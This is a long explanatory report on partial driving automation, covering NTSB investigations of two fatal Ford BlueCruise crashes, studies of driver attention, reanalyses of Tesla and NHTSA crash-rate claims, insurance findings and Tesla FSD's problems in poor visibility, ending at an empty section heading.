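At 9:48 p.m. a Ford Mach-E was heading east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph, 5 mph over the limit. A 1999 Honda CR-V had stopped in the centre lane. Investigators never found out why, though its driver had about four times Texas's legal blood alcohol limit. The Ford hit the Honda from behind without braking or swerving, and the Honda's driver died.

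The road was straight, dry and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. A driver in front of the Ford had seen the Honda and changed lanes, but she was probably at least five seconds ahead, so the NTSB ruled out a cut-out like the one at Culver City.

The Ford's driver, a 44-year-old man, was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. The car warned him twice to look at the road, 29 seconds and eight seconds before the impact. At the second warning he was about 880 feet from the Honda. With the reaction time and braking assumed for the earlier crashes, he needed about 430 feet to stop, so this warning came early enough for him to stop.

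He evidently looked up for long enough to satisfy the system but not for long enough to notice the Honda. The camera data for the last five seconds show this pattern:

| Where he looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

Throughout those five seconds, the system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Each look at the screen was shorter than the two-second maximum in NHTSA's guidelines for in-car displays, but he spent too little time watching the road between looks. The NTSB estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

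In a still image from two seconds before the impact, his left eye appears closed and his right eye only partly open. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue, and he may have been blinking.

### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

At 3:16 a.m. another Mach-E was heading north on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia at 72 mph, through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed both men, one of whom was standing beside the Elantra while the other was getting out of it.

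The NTSB estimated that the Ford's driver, a 23-year-old woman, had a blood alcohol concentration of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. A blood test also found cannabis. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case had no trial date when Newsday reported on it.

Twenty-six seconds before the crash, the car warned the driver to look at the road. For the last five seconds, the system recorded with high confidence that she was looking through the windscreen. But the still image shows her left hand around a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel.

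Investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar Mach-E and asked him to look at a phone held between the top of the steering wheel and the windscreen. The system consistently recorded him as looking at the road. The camera is on the steering column and can't see an object in that space, and the driver's eyes point in nearly the same direction whether he is looking at the phone or the road. The NTSB thought the woman had probably held her phone there to avoid the warnings.

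### Why neither car braked

The sensors had the same difficulty with stationary objects as those in the Tesla that hit a fire engine in Culver City. Ford responded by making the cruise control ignore stationary vehicles above 65 mph. A vehicle counts as stationary if the sensors have never detected it moving. Ford told the NTSB that it wanted to avoid false alarms, which are more likely at long range. The owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph cut-off.

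Both cars were going faster than that, so the only remaining system was automatic emergency braking. It has no upper speed limit for vehicles ahead, but it requires the combined camera and radar data to score five on a confidence scale from zero to five. The Philadelphia car stored its readings.

| Time before impact | What the sensors registered |
|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 seconds | A moving vehicle 233 feet ahead and to the right, probably a car that had just swerved around the Elantra |
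| 1.6 to 0.6 seconds | No vehicle |
| 0.4 seconds | A stationary vehicle 49 feet ahead, with zero confidence |
| Last 0.2 seconds | A request for a collision warning, which may never have sounded |

One second before the impact, the forward camera took a picture that shows the Elantra about 100 feet away, but the software registered no vehicle at that moment. The camera software never identified the Elantra as a threat, so the late detection probably came from the radar alone. The San Antonio car saved no comparable record. Ford suggested that the power had failed, but the car's hazard lights were still flashing when the police arrived.

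Ford said it did not expect the current generation of these systems to recognise a stationary car at highway speed at night. The main safety organisations had not tested for this. When Ford built the two cars, the American government and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tested emergency braking for a stopped vehicle at no more than 25 mph, and Euro NCAP tested it at about 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in all three programmes.

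A federal rule that applies to most new cars from September 2029 is more demanding. It requires emergency braking to avoid a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph and at least activate at speeds up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph, as in the San Antonio crash, would hit at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. The risk of serious or fatal injury would fall from about 76% to less than 1%.

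### Approved roads, unsuitable speeds

Both interstates were Blue Zones, so Ford's restriction of hands-free driving to mapped roads worked as intended, but it did not prevent the crashes. Cars also break down on motorways, where a stopped car is more dangerous because other traffic is travelling at 70 mph.

Ford allowed hands-free driving up to 80 mph. The limit on that part of Interstate 10 is 70 mph, so a law-abiding driver could let BlueCruise hold a speed at which the cruise control would not slow for a stopped car. A cap of 65 mph would have matched the domain more closely to what the cruise control could do. Drivers would have disliked going slower than the traffic around them, and the sensors might still have missed the Honda in the dark, but the car can enforce a speed cap more easily than almost any other condition.

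The case for limiting speed is stronger in the Philadelphia crash. At 45 mph, the driver would have had the Elantra in view for nearly eight seconds instead of five, assuming the car ahead did not block it. She would have needed about 200 feet to stop instead of 400, and the cruise control would have been able to respond to a stationary vehicle.

The car had Ford's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, which could have slowed it by adjusting the cruising speed to the posted limit plus a margin of up to 20 mph that the driver chooses. BlueCruise doesn't require this feature, and the NTSB inferred that it was off because the car was going 72 mph, more than 20 mph over the limit. Even with it on, the driver could have set it to allow 65 mph through the roadworks. The roadworks had also narrowed the lanes from 12 feet to 11, but this was still wide enough for a Blue Zone, so hands-free driving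 remained available.

### The NTSB's findings and Ford's reply

In both cases the NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond, which it linked to overreliance on the automation. It listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor in the San Antonio crash. For the Philadelphia crash, it listed the driver's speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed control properly with BlueCruise.

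The NTSB praised the restriction of hands-free driving to Blue Zones because it did not rely on drivers following instructions. But the hands-required mode could still run in unsuitable places, and the agency called that mode's 113 mph maximum "clearly excessive". The NTSB had not sent its 2017 recommendation to limit such systems to their intended conditions to Ford, which did not sell partial automation at the time.

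The board asked Ford to make these changes in new vehicles:

- Warn drivers about repeated short looks away from the road.
- Distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it.
- Time the warnings to keep drivers' eyes off the road as briefly as possible.
- Keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running. Drivers could turn it off, though neither of these drivers had.
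- Use the speed control to prevent excessive speeding, with margins suited to the road and to what the system can handle.

Ford told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", KVIA reported. That is fair, since the hardware mostly worked as designed, but the NTSB criticized the design itself. Ford also noted that one of the Ford drivers was drunk, and said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration", according to the journalist David Shepardson. Alcohol explains much about the Philadelphia crash, but police found no sign of intoxication in the Ford driver in San Antonio.

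NHTSA opened its own investigation in April 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the last stage before a possible recall, in January 2025. CBT News reported that it covers 129,222 vehicles from model years 2021 to 2024. By then NHTSA had identified 32 crashes and 2,004 reports of other incidents, but these totals include comparable Fords as well as the vehicles under investigation. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025), a letter to Ford, gives a narrower count of four frontal collisions involving Mach-Es with BlueCruise, two of them fatal. The agency had three BlueCruise investigations pending in March 2026, according to Shepardson, and the engineering analysis appears to still be open in late 2026.

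The crash reports are not enough to determine whether Ford's approach is safer than Tesla's. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes to NHTSA under the standing order on driving automation, and Tesla reported 2,439. But Ford, unlike Tesla, had not set up its data collection to detect crashes automatically. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called.

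### How testers rate the safeguards

None of the systems the IIHS rated in 2024 met all of its requirements for monitoring the driver. The testers check how accurately a system tracks the driver's eyes and head. They also have the driver hold a rectangular object in place of a phone, and they try to defeat the hands-on check, for example by hanging a weight on the wheel.

Consumer Reports has published its own ratings since 2023, and the two organisations sometimes disagree about the same vehicle. According to the NTSB, both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other makers' systems. Neither assesses how the cruise control responds to traffic, so a buyer comparing American ratings would not have learned that Ford's did not respond to stopped cars above 65 mph. Euro NCAP began testing such responses in 2024, and its tests now include approaching a stationary vehicle at up to 130 km/h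 (81 mph).

Euro NCAP also has stricter criteria for driver monitoring, which a car must meet to earn its top ratings.

| | 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning for one long look away | After 5 seconds | After 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Must be detected when they total 10 seconds out of 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | Usually 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds for repeated short looks |
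| Phone held near the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

A 2022 car can't fairly be faulted for missing a 2025 standard, but the standard shows that both loopholes can be closed. None of the San Antonio driver's last three looks at the road would have reset the European count. A more persistent warning might have kept his eyes on the road for the two seconds he needed, though he had not kept watching it after two earlier warnings.

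### What map limits cost

A map limit makes the feature unavailable on some roads where it might work well. Ford reduces this drawback by offering the hands-required mode almost everywhere, but the limit then does less to keep automatic steering off roads with crossing traffic. Applying the map limit to both modes would give more protection but make lane centring unavailable on many more roads.

Maps also go out of date. The Philadelphia car had Ford's latest map, which still gave the speed limit as 55 mph instead of the temporary 45. When the map and the camera disagree, Ford's speed control uses the sign the camera has read. If the camera had missed the 45 mph signs, the maximum margin of 20 mph over the map's limit would have allowed the car to do 75, slightly faster than it was going. The NTSB's inference that the speed control was off therefore depends on the camera having read those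 signs, and the car kept no record of whether it did.

Drivers may also be surprised when the car leaves an approved road or switches modes for another reason, such as the driver accelerating past 80 mph. During ten minutes of the San Antonio trip, the Ford twice changed from hands-free to hands-required mode and displayed a message to take the wheel, which the driver did within two seconds each time. In Philadelphia, the system went from standby to off, back to standby, then to hands-required and then to hands-free in under half a minute. Such rapid changes are hard to follow on the instrument panel. But the hands-required mode keeps steering, so a driver who misses the change to it is in less immediate danger than the Tesla drivers who switched off Autosteer without realising it.

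## What studies show about driver attention and crash rates

Studies on real roads show fairly consistently that drivers pay less attention when the car is steering. It is much harder to establish whether they crash more or less often as a result, because the best-known crash figures are based on incomplete mileage records or compare mostly motorway driving with mostly local driving.

### Why watching is harder than driving

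Long before cars could steer themselves, psychologists knew that people monitor poorly. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to spend two hours watching a pointer move round a blank clock face in regular steps, and to respond when it occasionally made a double step. The double steps were easy to see but infrequent, and the volunteers missed noticeably more of them after the first half-hour.

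In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers of automated industrial plants automate what they can and leave the operator to watch for failures, a job people do badly. An operator who rarely takes control also loses the practice needed to do it well.

*Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions* (Bauchwitz and Cummings, 2020) cites research showing that people with little to do while supervising an automated system become bored and less alert. In one of the cited studies, attention sometimes stayed low after the automation had switched off. Lane centring puts drivers in much the same position, so they may not yet be fully alert when the car hands back the steering.

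Making the steering more reliable may not make drivers more attentive. In its first Autopilot investigation, NHTSA relied on a 2012 General Motors study of how long drivers looked away from the road. Most glances lasted three seconds or less, with or without lane centring. But drivers whose cars centred perfectly may have taken slightly more long glances than drivers whose cars centred imperfectly. This would follow from Bainbridge's argument, since a driver who sees fewer faults has less reason to look for them.

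### What drivers did over a month

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent cars to volunteers for a month at a time and recorded what they did. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports the results of one of these studies, in which 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3.

The volunteers drove a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings about their attention, roughly one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel. Only 72 warnings escalated. Of those, 16 continued until the car locked the driver out of Autopilot, and one driver accounted for 12 of these lockouts.

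Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial warnings rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the warnings and how to respond to them. They also looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often around the warnings as the month went on. The steering-wheel check contributed to this, because about half the warnings came when the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. A driver who is often warned while holding the wheel will reasonably conclude that the check requires a nudge.

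The drivers' lapses around each warning were shorter but more frequent. This does not show that the drivers became more likely to crash, and IIHS acknowledged that the effect on safety is hard to measure.

In *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues studied 29 Boston-area drivers who each used a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's partial automation system, Pilot Assist, required hands on the wheel. Analysts coded video of driving above 25 mph on limited-access roads, noting when drivers ate, groomed themselves, handled a phone or used the car's controls.

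Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. All three were distracted more often with Pilot Assist on than when driving unaided. The first two groups became more distracted in the second fortnight. According to IIHS, the third was distracted from the start, for more than 30% of the time it used the system.

The third group, which drove after Volvo's second update made the warnings more urgent, was the most distracted. That is weak evidence against the new warnings, because the researchers had also changed the training and recruited more frequent motorway drivers for this group. The first two groups heard about the system's limits and the conditions it was designed for, while the third heard mainly about its benefits. The comparison can't separate these influences, but it raises the possibility that emphasizing a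 system's benefits affects how people supervise the car.

Both studies used small samples, but other research is consistent with their findings. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) had already described drivers being "lulled into a false sense of security over time". MIT researchers also measured where Tesla drivers looked just before and after they switched Autopilot off. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system*, lists this as one of four studies in which drivers using partial automation looked away from the road more often and for longer.

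An earlier MIT study gives some support to the opposite view. Researchers followed a mostly Tesla fleet over 323,384 miles and concluded that the drivers stayed vigilant enough to take over when Autopilot had trouble. This matters because a driver can glance away often and still look up at the right moments. But the drivers were mostly early adopters, and the distance was too short to reveal the rare failures that kill people. At the rates Tesla reports, a serious crash happens about once in several million miles.

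Le Page, Millar and colleagues, in *Driver perceptions of advanced driver assistance systems and safety*, summarise an analysis by Kim and colleagues of crashes and other dangerous moments. Driver assistance was on in 20% of them, and in 57% of those the driver was misusing it, for example by doing something else, taking both hands off the wheel or using it away from a highway. Without data on how often drivers do the same things without incident, the 57% figure can't show how much misuse raises risk. It also combines inattention with use on the wrong kind of road.

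The design of the steering may have some effect on driver attention. In an owner survey, IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* found that drivers whose cars let them adjust the steering without switching the system off were 40 to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most people nervous. Autopilot did not allow these adjustments when NHTSA tested it. The survey recorded only what owners said they would do, and cautious people may be more likely to choose cars that allow these adjustments.

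### Three Teslas, three sets of alerts

Drivers who have learned when a car gives warnings rely on those warnings being predictable. In March 2020 Bauchwitz and Cummings tested whether they were, using three 2018 Model 3s from a car-sharing service in North Carolina. The same person drove all three cars, on a motorway and on a closed track, and repeated each test about ten times per car. Cummings later testified against Tesla in the Key Largo case.

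| Test | Expected behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot at 70 mph with hands off the wheel | Warning after about 25 seconds | Average of just over 30 seconds |
| Autopilot at 25 mph, with painted lines and cones shifting the lane | Immediate warning and steering round the cones | Two cars avoided the cones every time and the third never did; no warning in 14 of 30 runs |
| Drifting towards the road edge at 35 mph, with only cruise control on | Warning and corrective steering | Neither in half the runs; steering in 21% |
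| Autopilot at 35 mph, with lane lines ending before two sharp bends | Warning within 0.4 seconds of losing the lines | First warning about 120, 640 or 1,250 feet into the bends |

All three cars did surprisingly well in the last test, following the unmarked bends and stopping safely in all 30 runs while the driver ignored every warning. Once the warnings began, their timing closely matched Tesla's specification, but the same car could give its first warning at very different points on the same bend. In ten runs, the first warning came only after the car had steered itself without lane lines for about 1,250 feet, or 24 seconds.

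The second car performed much worse than the others. It swung from side to side on the motorway and repeatedly hit the rumble strips. Seven of its 23 cycles of hands-free driving and warning ended with unsafe behaviour. This car had different software, all-wheel drive and a newer computer, and had received an update the night before testing began. With only three cars, the researchers could not tell which of these differences mattered, and the brightness of the sky may also have contributed.

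The results therefore don't establish how an average Model 3 behaved. They do show that two cars of the same model and year could differ enough to mislead a driver who switched from one to the other, or whose car had just received new software. The poor results for corrective steering also show that lane-keeping assist is an unreliable backup for a distracted driver.

### The 40% claim

When NHTSA closed its first investigation in January 2017, it reported that the crash rate of the Teslas it studied had fallen by almost 40% after Autosteer was installed. NHTSA had compared airbag crashes per mile before and after installation in 43,781 cars, counting all driving whether or not Autopilot was on. Even with perfect records, this comparison would have measured the effect of having Autosteer installed rather than the effect of using it.

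NHTSA did not publish the data behind the claim. Quality Control Systems Corp., a Maryland research firm, requested the data in February 2017 and sued four months later. NHTSA argued that releasing it would harm Tesla's competitive position. The government handed over the data in November 2018, after a court ruled against the agency.

Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) reconstructs NHTSA's calculation of crash rates before and after Autosteer was installed. NHTSA had counted 86 airbag crashes in 64.8 million miles before installation and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterwards, which works out to a 39% drop, from 1.33 to 0.81 crashes per million miles. But Tesla had not supplied the exact mileage at installation for most of the cars.

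| Mileage records | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Miles before (millions) | Airbag crashes after | Miles after (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Readings before and after, with a gap between | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| First reading after installation only | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| No installation reading; NHTSA assumed Autosteer came with the car | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |

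The error is clearest in the third row. NHTSA counted 15 crashes from before these cars had Autosteer but none of the miles they had driven by then, which inflated the pre-Autosteer crash rate.

The gap in the second row is about 58 million miles, which NHTSA left out. If the cars drove all those miles before installation, their crash rate rose from 0.44 to 0.71 per million miles. If they drove them all afterwards, it fell from 1.59 to 0.37. The records therefore can't even show whether this group's crash rate rose or fell.

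In the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate rose 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This is not good evidence that Autosteer caused crashes. The group is only 13% of the cars, and it had just 32 crashes before Autosteer and 64 after. If the crashes are treated as independent events, the plausible increase ranges from 4% to 143%. Tesla had also added other safety features over the same period, and NHTSA had no comparison group of Teslas without Autopilot. Quality Control Systems Corp. itself said it could not judge whether the data were trustworthy.

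NHTSA had already described its own assessment as "cursory" by May 2018. After the reanalysis appeared, the agency said it was reviewing the report "with interest", according to Autocar Professional's *Tesla safety rating labelled 'implausible' in new report*. The 40% figure should not be treated as evidence for or against Autopilot's safety.

### Correcting Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla began publishing its own crash statistics in 2018. Each quarter it reported the average miles between crashes with Autopilot on, with only "active safety features" such as emergency braking, and with neither. It counted a crash when an airbag or other active restraint deployed, and attributed it to Autopilot if the system had been on within five seconds of the impact.

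The figures for the first quarter of 2021 are 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot and 48.8 with active safety features only. Autopilot's rate is 51% lower, but drivers use it mostly on fast roads without junctions, where they crash less often per mile anyway.

*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) adjusts crash rates for road type using two outside sources. In an MIT study of mostly Tesla cars, 93% of Autopilot miles were on freeways, compared with 30% of miles driven without it. In a national study that filmed about 3,500 volunteers in their own cars, there were 2.01 times as many crashes per mile off freeways as on them.

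Let r be the crash rate on freeways. The rate elsewhere is then 2.01r, and the published average is a mixture of the two:

Autopilot: 0.93r + 0.07 × 2.01r = 23.9, so r ≈ 22.3

Without Autopilot: 0.30r + 0.70 × 2.01r = 48.8, so r ≈ 28.6

On the same type of road, Autopilot's crash rate is 22% lower than the rate without it, rather than 51% lower. Goodall estimates a rate for ordinary American driving by applying the national mix of 28% freeway and 72% other roads. With Autopilot, the estimate is 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 2.01 × 22.3, or about 38.6 crashes per 100 million miles, compared with about 49 without it.

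Across the 11 quarters Goodall studied, the crash rate with Autopilot averaged 43% lower than the rate without it before adjustment, and 10% lower after. In two of those quarters, the adjusted rate was higher with Autopilot.

The answer depends heavily on the figure of 2.01, and that figure depends on what counts as a crash. Goodall used crashes that were severe or serious enough to report to the police, the category he thought closest to Tesla's. For airbag crashes alone, the same national study shows a slightly lower rate off freeways than on them, but this is based on only about nine crashes. Police reports for all crashes suggest a larger difference. According to Cicchino, interstates carried 26% of American traffic in 2021 but had 10% of crashes, so other roads had 3.16 times as many crashes per mile driven.

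| Source of the road-risk ratio | Crashes off freeways relative to on them | Autopilot's rate compared with driving without it, early 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag crashes in the national study | 0.90 | 54% lower |
| Goodall's category | 2.01 | 22% lower |
| All police-reported crashes, interstates against other roads | 3.16 | 7% higher |

The last ratio is probably too high for Tesla's figures, because police reports include many minor collisions that don't set off an airbag. Better ratios are becoming available. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who work for the robotaxi company Waymo, calculated separate freeway and surface-street rates from police data in four states, broken down by severity and type of crash. Researchers would need Tesla's crashes sorted the same way to apply such rates properly.

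Driver age affects comparisons between Teslas and the average American car. In a survey of Tesla owners, fewer than 1% were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed drivers, and young drivers crash far more often. Goodall estimates that adjusting for age raises Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. The adjustment has little effect on the comparison between Autopilot and other Tesla driving if owners of all ages use Autopilot about equally.

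Tesla's definition of a crash is a bigger obstacle to national comparisons. Because few police-reported crashes set off an airbag, comparing Tesla's count with the police total would make Teslas look several times safer than they are. Goodall concluded that Tesla's threshold for counting a crash was too unclear for any direct comparison.

Other differences are harder to correct for. Drivers often switch Autopilot off before changing lanes or leaving a motorway, both relatively risky manoeuvres, and may use it less in bad weather. Manual driving therefore includes more of the difficult moments.

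In January 2023 Tesla revised its past crash rates, merging all driving without Autopilot into one category. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) compares the old and new versions.

| First quarter of 2021 | Crashes per 100 million miles, original | Crashes per 100 million miles, revised |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 23.9 | 21.6 |
| No Autopilot, active safety features on | 48.8 | Merged |
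| No Autopilot, no active safety features | 102.2 | Merged |
| All driving without Autopilot | Not given | 101.6 |

Autopilot had seemed about twice as safe as driving with active safety features. It seemed nearly five times as safe when compared with the merged category, which combined driving without Autopilot with and without those features. The merged rate of 101.6 could be a true average of the original two only if about 99% of the miles without Autopilot were driven with no active safety features. Yet emergency braking turns on by default at the start of every Tesla trip, and 93% of front crash-prevention systems were on in cars of various makes inspected at service departments.

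Goodall considered several explanations, including an unusual definition of "active safety features" and missing data, but could not determine which was right. The choice of baseline matters more than the correction for road type. For the same quarter, applying Goodall's ratio of 2.01 leaves Autopilot 66% ahead with the revised figures and 22% ahead with the original ones.

### What insurers found

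Insurance data avoid some of these problems because they come from outside the carmaker. IIHS and its sister body, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), produced the main studies. Insurers fund both bodies entirely, according to *Vehicle technology & automation from a safety and insurance perspective* (Wakeman, 2025). Insurers benefit from anything that reduces claims, so they have no obvious reason to understate how well a safety feature works.

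In an early study from 2018, HLDI found that Teslas with Autopilot enabled had 13% fewer collision claims, but no significant change in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property. In an early bulletin on Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, HLDI wrote that the system was "preventing crashes and reducing insurance losses", while calling for more research. But InsuranceNewsNet's *Benefits from advanced driver assistance systems are growing* noted that HLDI's study of ProPILOT on the 2017–18 Rogue covered just under 9,000 insured vehicle years, too few for a statistically significant result.

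The apparent benefit disappeared in HLDI's larger 2021 study. IIHS (2024) reports that Nissan Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and that adding ProPILOT did not reduce them further. On BMWs and Minis, warning and braking reduced such claims by 13%. Cars that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer claims, but they had better emergency braking too. Adding lane centring made no significant difference.

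Claims records do not show what type of road a crash happened on or whether the system was running, so thousands of car-park scrapes could hide a benefit on motorways. Cicchino therefore used police reports from 17 states. She looked only at rear-end and lane-departure crashes, which partial automation is most likely to prevent, and examined limited-access roads separately.

On those roads, Rogues with ProPILOT had 26% fewer rear-end crashes than Rogues with emergency braking alone, and 25% fewer lane-departure crashes than those with only lane-keeping assist. Both results were at the edge of statistical significance. But the reductions were larger, at 43% and 31%, on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would rarely use ProPILOT, so something other than the automation was probably responsible. Better headlights are probably part of the reason, since Rogues with ProPILOT tended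 to have them and the difference in lane-departure crashes was greatest in the dark.

Cicchino acknowledges that this check is limited because she knew how far the cars had travelled in total but not on which roads. If ProPILOT buyers did more of their driving on motorways, her method would understate the benefit there and exaggerate it on slow roads. In the BMW results, partial automation made no significant difference on either type of road, so there is no similar pattern to explain. The estimated reduction in lane-departure crashes on limited-access roads was 11%, with a range from a 32% reduction to a 17% increase.

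That range is too wide to rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm. Either would be hard to detect because drivers use these systems for a small share of their miles. In one trial, Volvo drivers used Pilot Assist for 8 to 20% of their miles on limited-access roads, depending on the version. If a system prevented a fifth of crashes while running and drivers used it for 15% of their miles, total crashes would fall by only 3%. IIHS concluded that partial automation is a convenience feature "like power windows or heated seats". The data are a good reason not to call it a safety feature, but they do not show that it has no effect on crashes.

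### The best case for a benefit, and the missing data

Driver assistance may have a net safety benefit. Adaptive cruise control keeps longer gaps than many drivers do, which reduces tailgating. In a study of Cadillac drivers that Cicchino cites, hard braking was less common with Super Cruise on than with manual driving or cruise control alone in similar conditions. Continuous steering could also prevent some drifts that lane-keeping assist would catch too late. Goodall's 10% advantage for Autopilot and HLDI's early result for Tesla also suggest a benefit. Although drivers are plainly more distracted, the insurance studies have not detected a rise in crashes.

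This makes a small benefit on motorways plausible, at least for drivers who keep watching the road. The effect on total crashes can't be large, because rear-end collisions and unintentional lane departures on interstates make up only 6% of crashes reported to American police, and emergency braking already prevents many such crashes.

An overall benefit could also hide a danger on roads other than freeways. In Goodall's figures, 93% of Autopilot miles are on freeways, and the crash risk is twice as high on other roads. If Autopilot reduced freeway crashes by 10%, it could raise the crash rate on other roads by about two-thirds before the overall benefit disappeared. Tesla could therefore publish a favourable average while Autopilot was doing serious harm outside its operational design domain, and preventing its use there would improve the average further.

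Even the 93% figure does not measure use inside the domain. The MIT data included speed limits, and Goodall treated every road with a limit of 55 mph or more as a freeway. The highways where the two Florida drivers hit crossing trucks had limits of 65 and 55 mph, so both would count as freeways, although Tesla's manual excluded them.

To find out how many crashes domain enforcement would prevent, researchers would need figures for all crashes and miles driven with Autopilot on and off, separated by weather and by whether the road was limited-access. They would also need to know how attentive drivers were on each type of road, which the month-long Volvo study could not show because it analysed only limited-access roads. Police reports do not record whether partial automation was running, and NHTSA's standing order does not require carmakers to report the miles driven. Tesla could probably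 produce most of these figures from its cars' data, but its published safety reports combine all roads into a single number.

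## Full Self-Driving (Supervised): allowing more roads instead of restricting them

Tesla never confined Autosteer to the highways it was designed for. It developed a second system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), for nearly all roads. In January 2026, it announced that new cars would no longer come with Autosteer. FSD follows a navigation route, changes lanes, stops for signals and signs, and turns at junctions. It is still a Level 2 system, so the driver must always watch the road and remains responsible for the car.

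Tesla gave a test version of Full Self-Driving to selected American owners in October 2020 and to every North American buyer of the package in November 2022. It later added the word "(Supervised)" to the name. By March 2026, NHTSA estimated that 3.2 million cars had the system.

### What the wider domain changes

Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) points out that FSD's operational design domain is much broader than Autopilot's was and now includes quiet residential streets. A driver who used FSD on the road in Key Largo would be following Tesla's instructions. The car is supposed to stop at the sign there, and to respond to crossing vehicles like the trucks at Williston and Delray Beach. If it does both reliably, Tesla has fixed the most dangerous part of the old mismatch by improving the system instead of restricting it.

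But the domain also includes weather, light and traffic, which are harder for a car to check than its position on a map. The driver's job gets harder too, because a city street has more to watch than a motorway, and it is easier to stop watching when the system makes fewer mistakes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that lane centring makes a dangerous error once every 100 miles on ordinary roads and its driver misses one error in 100, so an uncaught error occurs every 10,000 miles. A better system makes an error once every 2,000 miles, but its driver has come to trust it and misses one in 20, so an uncaught error occurs every 40,000 miles. Errors per mile have fallen by a factor of 20, but uncaught errors per mile have fallen by a factor of only four. If people also use the better system for ten times as many miles, the total number of uncaught errors is two and a half times as high. Whether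 that is a bad result depends on how often the same people would have crashed driving those miles themselves.

### Glare, dust and fog

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone. To compensate, it developed what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver. This is a form of domain enforcement, but the software has to detect the problem from the degraded images themselves. A washed-out patch of image can look much the same whether the road ahead is empty or a car is hidden in the glare.

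NHTSA opened an investigation into this software in October 2024, after four crashes. By the time it closed that stage of the investigation on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

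A late warning does little good here. At 65 mph, a driver with the reaction time and braking assumed for the earlier crashes must notice a hazard at least 3.6 seconds before reaching it to stop in time. In fog that hides everything beyond 60 metres, the same driver can stop in time only at about 45 mph or less, so the car has to slow down before anyone sees an obstacle. Low sun also dazzles the driver, who may be least able to take over just when the cameras fail.

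Radar works in glare and fog, and even the older units tracked moving vehicles well, so it might have helped in some of these crashes. It would have helped less with stopped vehicles, and NHTSA has not published whether the vehicles ahead were moving or stopped.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, but Tesla did not report it to NHTSA until 27 June 2024. Tesla began developing an update to the detection software the next day. It later calculated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it at the time. On an earnings call in April 2025, the company said its "direct photon-counting" technique eliminated the loss of vision caused by glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the detection update or which cars had it.

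The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis to find out, and added six more recent incidents for review. An engineering analysis can lead to a recall, and this one appears to be still open in late 2026. The nine crashes, a small number among millions of cars, may be an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD on, and NHTSA thinks this could have led to under-reporting during part of the period.

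### Red lights, wrong lanes and railway crossings

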